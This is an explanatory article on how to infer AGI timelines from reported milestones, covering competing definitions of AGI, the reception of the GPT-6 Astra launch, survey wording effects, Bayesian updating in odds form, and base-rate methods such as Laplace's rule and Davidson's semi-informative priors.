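# Inferring AGI timelines from reported capability milestones and base rates

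## What is being inferred when a milestone is taken as a sign of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Several of the largest AI companies have made it their goal, and investors and governments want to know when it will arrive. Nobody can measure that date directly, so forecasters rely on milestones, which are things an AI system does for the first time, such as setting a record score, producing a proof or finishing a job. Each milestone leads somebody to conclude that AGI must be close. That conclusion takes more steps than it seems to, and people who disagree about it often dispute different steps.

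People disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also quotes him as saying of AGI's arrival that "it might be about this model". A few days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, disagreed. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The ARC Prize Foundation was impressed that Astra had come close to a perfect score on its test, but wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on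 ARC-AGI-3*, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

### Four links between an event and a forecast

To get from a launch like this one to a belief about AGI, a reader has to accept four separate claims:

1. An event happened.
2. A report describes the event correctly.
3. The event shows that the system has a certain ability.
4. That ability makes near-term AGI more likely, where "near-term" means by the end of 2036.

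A break anywhere stops the inference, however solid the rest of it is.

Nobody disputes that Astra exists, and ARC Prize ran its own tests on it. The reporting was a little less secure. By the day after the launch, Fortune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) carried a correction, because it had named the wrong cybersecurity test, and a clarification of the conditions under which Astra got its ARC score. Brockman's claim also became firmer as others repeated it. According to Forlini, he told reporters that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) cites a report from The New Stack that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, answered that it was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls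 out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) omits these hedges. It has some basis, since Axios also reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. But a reader who saw only the headline would mistake a personal view about a fuzzy term for an announcement.

Most of the critics questioned whether the milestones show the ability they are taken to show. The ARC-AGI-3 test records how a system explores unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, what goals it works out and how many actions it needs. Walsh complained that this covers "a very specific part of AGI". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that the hype "moves far too quickly from performance on particular tests" to talk of an era. ARC Prize concedes that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The same doubt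 applies to OpenAI's video, in which Astra formats a legal contract and books a tennis court. Axios noted that it remains to be seen whether the model can do such work in the real world without critical errors.

Someone can also accept that a model has an ability without taking it as a sign of AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the idea of AGI two decades ago, has been using Astra. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He accepts that the model is useful but doubts that this kind of usefulness is what AGI requires.

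### The words forecasters use

An AGI *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Properly stated, it gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year, such as 10% by one year and 50% by a later one. People usually quote only the 50% year, the median, which leaves out how widely the probability spreads on either side.

A forecaster's *prior* is the probability she held before a launch. She then has to judge how far the milestone should move her from it. One way to set a sensible prior is to use a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. If 3 in 20 comparable projects had succeeded within ten years, the base rate would be 15%. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reference class. One could compare Astra's launch with several earlier occasions when a prominent person said that AGI had arrived. For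 example, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang said so on a podcast in March 2026, when his interviewer proposed to count an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. One could also compare Astra with technologies that a rich industry set out to build, some of which arrived on schedule. Both classes are defensible, and they may give different numbers.

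### Three families of definition

These calculations depend on what would count as AGI, and the term has no fixed definition. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, coined it in 1997 in a paper for a nanotechnology conference. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in the early 2000s. Kahn traces how companies and researchers have since attached quite different tests to it.

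One family of definitions is based on *economic work*. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn cites reporting by The Information that a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under the charter's definition, Astra's skill at operating a computer is the interesting part of the launch, because so much paid work consists of filling in forms and moving between programs. Brockman stressed this. The evidence is still thin, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was absent from the launch. A product launch can't show whether a system passes the profit test. Rebecca Johnson objects to the whole family on more basic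 grounds, arguing that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move without any change in the machine.

Definitions based on *breadth of cognitive tasks* are closer to the one given at the start. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed testing systems on ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and calling a system AGI only if it at least matches the median adult on all ten. In 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had used a similar list of ten domains, with a well-educated adult as the standard, and gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 57%. Under the DeepMind rule, a system's lowest result relative to people determines whether it qualifies, and a large gain where it was already strong does not change that result. A record on a reasoning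 test is therefore weak evidence that AGI has arrived, unless the same advance also fixed the system's memory or its ability to learn from experience, which the DeepMind researchers listed among the weak spots of current models.

The last family looks at *efficiency of learning*. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, holds that intelligence shows in how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, the Astra result is much stronger evidence. In one of ARC Prize's test set-ups, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and the foundation had expected that measure to remain a dividing line between people and machines. But "any skill" covers far more than a set of games, and the count of actions starts when the game does, so it leaves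 out training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. Someone who counts training as part of learning will find Astra very inefficient despite this result.

On another reading, AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. In his view, Astra raises the ability of something that already exists, so it can hardly be a sign that AGI is on its way.

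Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

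### The exchange in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in Nature in February, treated the dispute more carefully and answered yes. Its four authors are academics in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common informal definition, which readers quoted in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

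The comment then argues mostly by rejecting requirements for general intelligence, which Erika Johnson lists in the University of California's account of it. General intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, and it need not copy or exceed the human brain. The comment proposes judging machines as we judge other people, by accumulating evidence from behaviour. It sorts the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any human achieves. It claims that language models already meet the first two. To the objection that these models need far more data than a child does, it replies that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took a single year.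 That reply simply rejects definitions of intelligence based on efficiency, so a follower of Chollet has no reason to accept it.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version of their argument. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They argue that the term used to mean robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that a benchmark cannot establish this because it isolates a narrow skill and developers can train towards it. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same output. Pigeons, for example, can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures are new to them, yet nobody credits them with abstract thought. In a study they cite, language models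 often reached the same verdicts as human raters on the reliability of news sources, but stayed confident in cases where the humans withheld judgment for lack of evidence.

How much the pigeons matter depends on what one wants the word for. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related point at Daily Nous, that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question without having any intelligence. This objection to calling the machine intelligent seems right to philosophers who care about mechanism, but irrelevant to a forecaster whose definition concerns what a system can do. A strange inner process matters to the forecaster only if it makes failures on unfamiliar tasks more likely. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think it does, and that part of their case is empirical. Some of their support is weaker than it looks. The studies they cite on how few workplace tasks AI can perform date from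 2023, and relying on economic estimates fits poorly with their complaint that others have redefined AGI in economic terms.

Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do but later dismiss tasks involving the body as an "anthropocentric bias". Both sides in Nature were looking at much the same test results, but they disagree about what those results show about ability and which ability the word AGI refers to. If Chen and colleagues are right, the September launch could not have brought AGI any nearer, because AGI had arrived before February.

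### How far wording alone moves a date

AI researchers' timelines depend heavily on which definition of advanced AI they are asked about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others concerned "full automation of labor", the point at which the same is true of every *occupation*. Both sets of questions included instructions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

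The forecasts for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, though the two sound nearly identical. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause of the gap, and they note that the questions differed in more than the definition. Only the version about tasks asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The version about occupations first asked respondents about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had them name a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought the difficulties to mind. Some people may also have considered adoption despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment.

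The phrasing of a question can affect forecasts even when the definition is fixed. Half of the respondents named the year by which machine intelligence would have a given probability of existing, and the other half named the probability that it would exist by a given year. The first method put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

The gap also appears in the next round of the survey, whose answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives that round's dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the earlier date from the 2023 survey had circulated far more widely than the later one. He pooled the answers to the two questions, with some changes of method, and got a median of 2073.

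The difference is large for a forecast that ends in 2036. With the wording about tasks, the 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 20% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047, so their probability of arrival by 2036 lies between those figures. With the wording about occupations, the combined forecast did not reach 10% until 2037.

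## How much should one milestone move a forecast?

A hypothetical forecaster has settled on one definition of AGI and gives it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. She picks a milestone, such as an AI system running a small shop at a profit for a year, and a date by which it might happen. She gives the milestone a 60% chance of happening by that date if AGI is near, and a 30% chance if it is not. A base rate could supply a prior like the 20%, but all three numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

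### Bayes' rule in odds form

The formula for combining these numbers is *Bayes' rule*, which is simplest when written with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or one chance for and four against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if AGI is near, divided by how probable it is if AGI is not near. For the shop it is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. If the milestone happens, the odds go from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. (This assumes that it really happened. Any chance that the report is false or inflated pulls the ratio towards 1.)

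If the date passes and no AI has run a shop at a profit, that is also evidence. The probability of that outcome is 0.4 if AGI is near and 0.7 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 4/7. The forecaster's odds that AGI is near fall from 1:4 to 1:7, and her probability falls from 20% to 12.5%.

If a forecaster gives near-term AGI a 20% chance, a result that is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't should raise her estimate to only about 33%. To go above 50%, she would need a result more than 4 times as likely if AGI is near, and to reach 90%, one 36 times as likely.

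### Why the two outcomes average back to 20%

The same example is easier to see as 100 imagined cases, 20 of which have AGI by the end of 2036.

| | Milestone by the date | No milestone by the date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| AGI is not near | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The milestone happens in 36 cases, and AGI is near in 12 of those, or 33.3%. It doesn't happen in the other 64, and AGI is near in 8 of those, or 12.5%. Weighting each percentage by how often its outcome occurs gives 0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 12% + 8% = 20%, the figure she started with.

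The milestone sorts the 20 cases with AGI into two columns without changing their number. So the average of a forecaster's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must equal her current probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). A forecaster who is certain that next year's news will raise her probability from 20% to 30% should already be at 30%.

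Yudkowsky's example comes from seventeenth-century witch trials, as described by a priest who heard the confessions of the condemned. A bad life was taken as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but so was a good one, since witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Each trial used only one half of this argument, so the mistake was hard to spot. A forecaster would make the same mistake by taking a record score as proof that AGI is close, and a poor score as proof that the companies are keeping their best models secret. The simplest protection is to write down beforehand what each outcome would mean.

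The principle applies only to the average change in a forecast. A forecaster can consistently think that the next piece of news will probably raise the forecast slightly, as long as the less likely news would lower it a lot.

### Expected results and impressive results

Some milestones would arrive whether or not AGI is near. If the forecaster gives next year's models a 0.95 probability of beating this year's on a coding test in either case, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 and her forecast stays at 20%. The two probabilities are rarely exactly equal. If they were 0.95 with AGI near and 0.90 otherwise, a success would raise her forecast to 21%, while a failure, with a ratio of 0.05 / 0.10, would lower it to 11%. The test is therefore still worth watching, even though the likely result would barely change her forecast.

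An impressive result can also leave a forecast almost unchanged. Suppose a feat has a probability of 0.05 if AGI is near and 0.04 if it isn't. It would surprise almost everyone because both probabilities are low, but their ratio is only 1.25, so a 20% forecast that AGI is near would rise to just 24%. The size of the update depends on that ratio, however unlikely the feat was.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded that July, Rob Wiblin (2026) called the result impressive but thought its bearing on AGI very unclear. Mathematicians had given him reasons why a model might disprove the conjecture before a person did. Most mathematicians believed it, so few were trying to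 refute it. The proof used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, which suits a system with encyclopaedic knowledge. It was also so laborious that a mathematician who had started on the same approach gave up. These factors would help a model whether or not AGI is near, so they make the result more probable in both cases and bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. OpenAI also had not disclosed how much computing it had spent on other open problems before it solved this one.

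Wiblin said he would update more if models began to have sudden insights that recast a whole mathematical problem, because their training does not directly reward such insights and even the best human mathematicians seldom have them. In the terms used here, he thinks such insights would be much less likely if AGI were far off than if it were near.

### Several milestones with one cause

Suppose the shop milestone happens and then a second one does, also with a probability of 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.3 if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 2 for each milestone is right only if the first would not help predict the second for someone who already knew whether AGI was near. In that case, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

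Milestones often fail this condition because they come from the same training run or the same new technique. The second ratio must then use probabilities that account for the first success. If a system that can run a shop will very probably manage a warehouse too, those probabilities might be 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.8 if it is not. The ratio is 1.125, which moves the forecaster from 33% to 36%, well short of 50%.

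The error from treating related milestones as independent grows with the number of milestones. If a forecaster starts at 20% and multiplies in five milestones with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, she ends up at 89%. If the last four largely follow from the first, so that each adds a ratio of only 1.125, she should end up at 44%.

### Milestones that fail to arrive

How much a missed milestone matters depends on how firmly the forecaster expected it. If she gave it a probability of 0.9 with AGI near and 0.6 without, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.4 and lowers her forecast of near-term AGI from 20% to 6%. If she gave it only 0.05 and 0.02, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.98 and her forecast falls only to 19.5%. The fact that AI has not yet cured a major disease is therefore weak evidence against near-term AGI, unless somebody had good reason to expect the cure by now.

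Missed milestones are easy to overlook because companies rarely publicize what their models still can't do. A forecaster who updates only when she reads news will therefore move her AGI forecast earlier most of the time.

### An update stated in advance

Forecasters seldom publish their likelihood ratios, but we can sometimes work them out. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) gave an 8% probability that, between 2022 and 2025, an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano guessed that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (*Transformative AI*, a term related to AGI, means AI powerful enough to remake the economy.) Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so his implied ratio was 2, the same as in the shop example.

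He did not say how far his forecast would fall if 2025 ended without a gold, but it can be calculated from conservation of expected evidence. Given an 8% chance of rising from 25% to 40%, he should have planned to fall to 23.7% otherwise, since 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%. The drop is small because he already thought a gold was very unlikely.

Christiano also said he would not update on a silver or bronze, and would update less on a gold won without solving the hardest problems. A former contestant explained in the comments that the five easiest problems in 2015 were of kinds that a specialised program might grind through, so a system could have scored 35 points out of 42 without anything like the ability needed for the sixth. A prediction market on the question eventually resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

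The bet was partly about whose judgment to trust, and the same arithmetic applies to that question. Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a win favoured him by 2 to 1. A miss would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. One commenter thought that doubling anyone's relative weight was far too strong when neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely accepted this, replying that observers wanted to compare two broad views of AI, and that a bet between two people who had each thought for a few hours was imperfect evidence about those views.

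### Rob Wiblin's tally for 2026

Wiblin (2026) gave no likelihood ratios in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, but he recorded his expectations in January 2026, before the evidence came in. He said he would be pretty shocked to see fully automated AI research and development in 2027, but found it imaginable for 2028, given some surprising breakthroughs, and plausible by 2029 or 2030. Such automation is a narrower event than AGI because it requires only that AI systems do all the work of improving AI.

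By July he had eight items to set against those expectations.

| Evidence | How it compared with what Wiblin expected | AGI sooner or later? |
|---|---|---|
| Very useful AI agents | Arrived about a year early | Sooner |
| AI companies' revenue | Grew even faster than he had anticipated | Sooner |
| AI's help with Anthropic's own research | The company now reported a significant speed-up | Sooner |
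| Anthropic's Mythos model | Capabilities jumped three months ahead of schedule | Sooner |
| Cost of letting models think for longer | Lower than he had believed | Sooner |
| Length of task that models can complete | Kept doubling every four months, as he expected | No change |
| OpenAI's result in mathematics | He already expected models to be very good at mathematics | Ambiguous |
| Messy real-world work | Models were still pretty bad at it | Later |

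On balance, Wiblin shortened his timeline to AGI by about one year. He also moved each of his January categories forward a step, so he now considered full automation of AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He said the right update depends on what a person had been predicting.

Task length is the clearest case. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Wiblin's forecast already assumed that time horizons would double every four months, or grow eightfold in a year, so he did not update on that trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports an earlier forecast of slower growth, with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and only a 20% chance of less than about 15. Early in the year, METR already estimated about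 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's newest model at the time. METR has few tasks that long, so the paper does not take the exact figure literally, but the result was still a surprise.

The item about cost also depends on Wiblin's earlier views. In January he had argued that much of the recent progress came from giving models more time to think, and that this was becoming too expensive to continue. An analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research later found that, on METR's tasks, the cost of using AI had stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human. So part of his move towards earlier AGI in July reversed a move towards later AGI in January, and that part doesn't apply to someone who never accepted the January argument.

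A score of five to one also overstates how lopsided the evidence was, because several of the five items share a cause. Wiblin traces the arrival of useful agents to one coding model, Claude Opus 4.5. Companies then paid for such agents, which increased revenue. Anthropic's researchers used them too, and the company reported that Claude was writing 80% of its merged code. It also reported that Claude's success rate on harder, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months, and Wiblin thinks most of the gain came from switching to Mythos. If better coding models explain four of the items, a forecaster should not multiply four separate ratios.

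Wiblin counted the Mythos jump as a single gain instead of a permanent acceleration. When the model appeared, six months of progress seemed to have taken three, and a lasting change in pace would bring AGI much closer. But Mythos's successor improved only at the old rate, so he concluded that Anthropic had probably trained an unusually large model earlier than the trend predicted.

The size of an update of "about a year" depends on the shape of the forecast. Suppose somebody gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2036 and 22% by the end of 2037. Moving her whole forecast a year earlier raises her figure for 2036 to 22%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A one-year shift moves more probability for Wiblin, who thinks a good deal could happen within a few years. But it is still a modest response to half a year that he describes as full of surprises, and it came before the release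 of GPT-6 Astra.

### Ryan Greenblatt and GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt, who also forecasts the full automation of AI research and development, updated in the opposite direction in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, he gave full automation a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, he lowered these probabilities to about 15% and 45%.

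GPT-5 was not a step backwards, and progress in 2025 was faster than before. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Someone who had expected the old pace to continue could have moved their AGI forecast earlier in response.

Greenblatt had expected more because companies were rapidly scaling up *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. In May, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) had estimated that companies had enough chips for around 30 times as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI had used for o3, its leading model at the time. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that this would bring time horizons of 8 hours by the time he wrote about GPT-5. It didn't,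 and that was the main reason for his update.

The same evidence moved Greenblatt's two forecasts by different amounts. Going from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of 0.53, and going from 50% to 45% implies 0.82. This makes sense because merely steady progress is much harder to reconcile with full automation in under four years than in eight. Greenblatt calculated that reaching even an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 would take doublings every 96 days. He gave this perhaps a 25% chance and thought more work would remain afterwards. For 2033, he saw a reasonable case for raising his forecast, since another year of fast growth made the trend look more dependable, but he did not think it outweighed his disappointment.

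By conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster who lowers a forecast after slow progress should have been prepared to raise it after fast progress. Greenblatt does not say how likely he had thought the faster path was. If he had given it a one-in-three chance, and the slower path lowered his forecast from 25% to 15%, then the faster path should have raised it to 45%, because 1/3 × 45% + 2/3 × 15% = 25%. A reader who thinks that rise is too large should also think the fall is too large, or else think the faster path was more likely than one in three.

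One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too much to one release. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have aimed for a model that was cheap to run rather than the strongest one it could build. If so, an unremarkable GPT-5 was fairly likely even if progress was rapid, and the likelihood ratio should be closer to 1. This is a fair objection to an update based on GPT-5 alone, but it has less force against Greenblatt's, which also drew on several other large training runs that had produced no big jump.

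Within a year he reversed the change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) put full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, perhaps 26%. Going from 15% to 26% requires a likelihood ratio of 2, which almost exactly undoes the earlier 0.53. In late 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding models beat his expectations. He writes that this alone didn't change his forecast much, since some releases are bound to be large jumps. Then the next Claude model beat his expectations again. He had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the systems could easily check their own work.

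Greenblatt also warns against double-counting the speedup that more useful AI brings to AI research. His forecast had always assumed that progress would accelerate as automation got closer, so the speedup is not a further reason to expect full automation soon.

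## What do base rates say about when AGI will arrive?

The forecaster in the shop example started from an arbitrary 20%. The history of AI research offers one way to choose a better starting probability. People usually date the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. By any definition under which AGI has not yet arrived, researchers have now worked for 70 years without building it. A forecaster who knew nothing else could ask how likely AGI is to arrive next year, given that it did not arrive in any of the last 70.

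### Laplace's rule of succession

Dividing successes by attempts gives a probability of zero, which would rule out every invention that nobody has made yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace met the same difficulty from the other side when he asked how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown probability *p* of a sunrise, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. Updating on the record then gives his *rule of succession*:

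chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before dividing. After 70 years without AGI, it gives a chance of 1/72 for 2027, then 1/73 for 2028 if AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, and so on. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2036 is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81. The chance that it arrives in those ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

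In 1956, with no trials yet, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, but the rule cannot take that into account. Its estimate today is cautious only because 70 failures have lowered it from an absurdly high starting point.

The early predictions also depend on the length of each trial. Counting the first decade as 120 monthly trials raises the probability from 91% to 99%, and counting it as five two-year trials lowers it to 83%, though nothing about AI is different. The choice hardly matters now (monthly trials give 12.5% for the next ten years), but only because so many failures outweigh the starting assumption.

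The same flaw affects the familiar rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The rule predicts that a month-old building will be demolished in about another month, because it doesn't account for what we know about buildings.

### Davidson's four inputs

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but replaces its starting assumption. Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risks. He considers what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only the resources going into AI research each year and that AGI had not arrived. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than paying the human.

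His model has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability*, *f*, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes*, *v*, is the number of imaginary successes in the record at the start. A smaller *v* makes the estimate fall faster with each failure. Laplace's rule uses 1.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or some amount of research or computation.

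After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

The first term in the denominator, 1/*f*, reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone tried, and each failure adds 1/*v* to the denominator. If *f* is 1/100 and *v* is 1, the yearly chance falls to 1/150 after 50 failures and 1/200 after 100. If *v* is 0.1 instead, 50 failures lower it to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is far too large a drop for an unsurprising run of bad luck. If *v* is 10, even 100 failures lower it only to 1/110, which he thinks is too small a drop. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Setting *v* to 1 also makes *f* easy to interpret, because an *f* of 1/100 then means an even chance of success within the first 99 years.

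The products cancel for *v* = 1 just as they did under Laplace's rule. The chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1). For the ten years after 70 failures, that gives:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72, or 1.4% | 10/81, or 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170, or 0.6% | 10/179, or 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370, or 0.3% | 10/379, or 2.6% |

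Davidson's own figures for 2036 are higher (20%, 8.9% and 4.2%) because they cover the 16 years from the end of 2020, six of which have now passed.

The 70 failures have cut the yearly chance under Laplace's rule to a thirty-sixth of what it was, but they have cut the chance for *f* = 1/300 by less than a fifth. So a long record of failure mainly lowers optimistic forecasts. With yearly trials since 1956 and *v* = 1, even a forecaster who had been certain of success in 1957 could not now put the chance of AGI in the next decade above 12.5%. A sceptic who puts that chance at 1% can't justify it by the failures alone and must also have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

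The other inputs matter less when *f* is small. With *f* = 1/100, lowering *v* to 0.5 reduces the chance from 5.6% to about 4%. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises it from 5.6% to 7.4%. The count could also start in 5000 BC, since people have arguably tried to automate their work since ancient times. Technology changed very slowly for most of that period, so Davidson weights each year by the pace of technological progress. The millennia before 1956 then amount to only about 139 modern years of failure, and the chance falls from 5.6% to about 3%. Counting every year equally would make it tiny.

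### Choosing a reference class

Almost everything therefore depends on *f*, which Davidson takes from base rates. This raises the same *reference class problem* as Astra's launch, because nothing about an event itself determines which class to compare it with. AGI is a goal of a scientific field, a hard intellectual problem and a technology that might transform work. Davidson uses several classes and works out what each implies about *f*. The third column below shows his values converted to the present, using yearly trials since 1956 and *v* = 1.

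| Reference class | Implied first-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate; 1/50 on an optimistic one | Above 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | Somewhat |
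| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 5.6%, or below 2.6% | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% | Least |

For the scientific fields, Davidson lists 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. The list omits projects that failed, so his conservative estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success in a century of effort. He uses the high-impact technologies of 2020 to check that estimates of *f* are not too high. He supposes that researchers are pursuing ten such technologies, and the number he expects to arrive in ten years is below 0.5. If *f* were large for all ten, the model would predict far more of these technologies than anyone expects.

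The limit from transformative technologies assumes that history contains two such developments, but Davidson concedes that none may be comparable to AGI. Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, which collects historical evidence relevant to AI, found that an open conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI, and conjectures resemble AGI less than the other reference classes do. The classes that resemble it most have few cases or badly selected ones.

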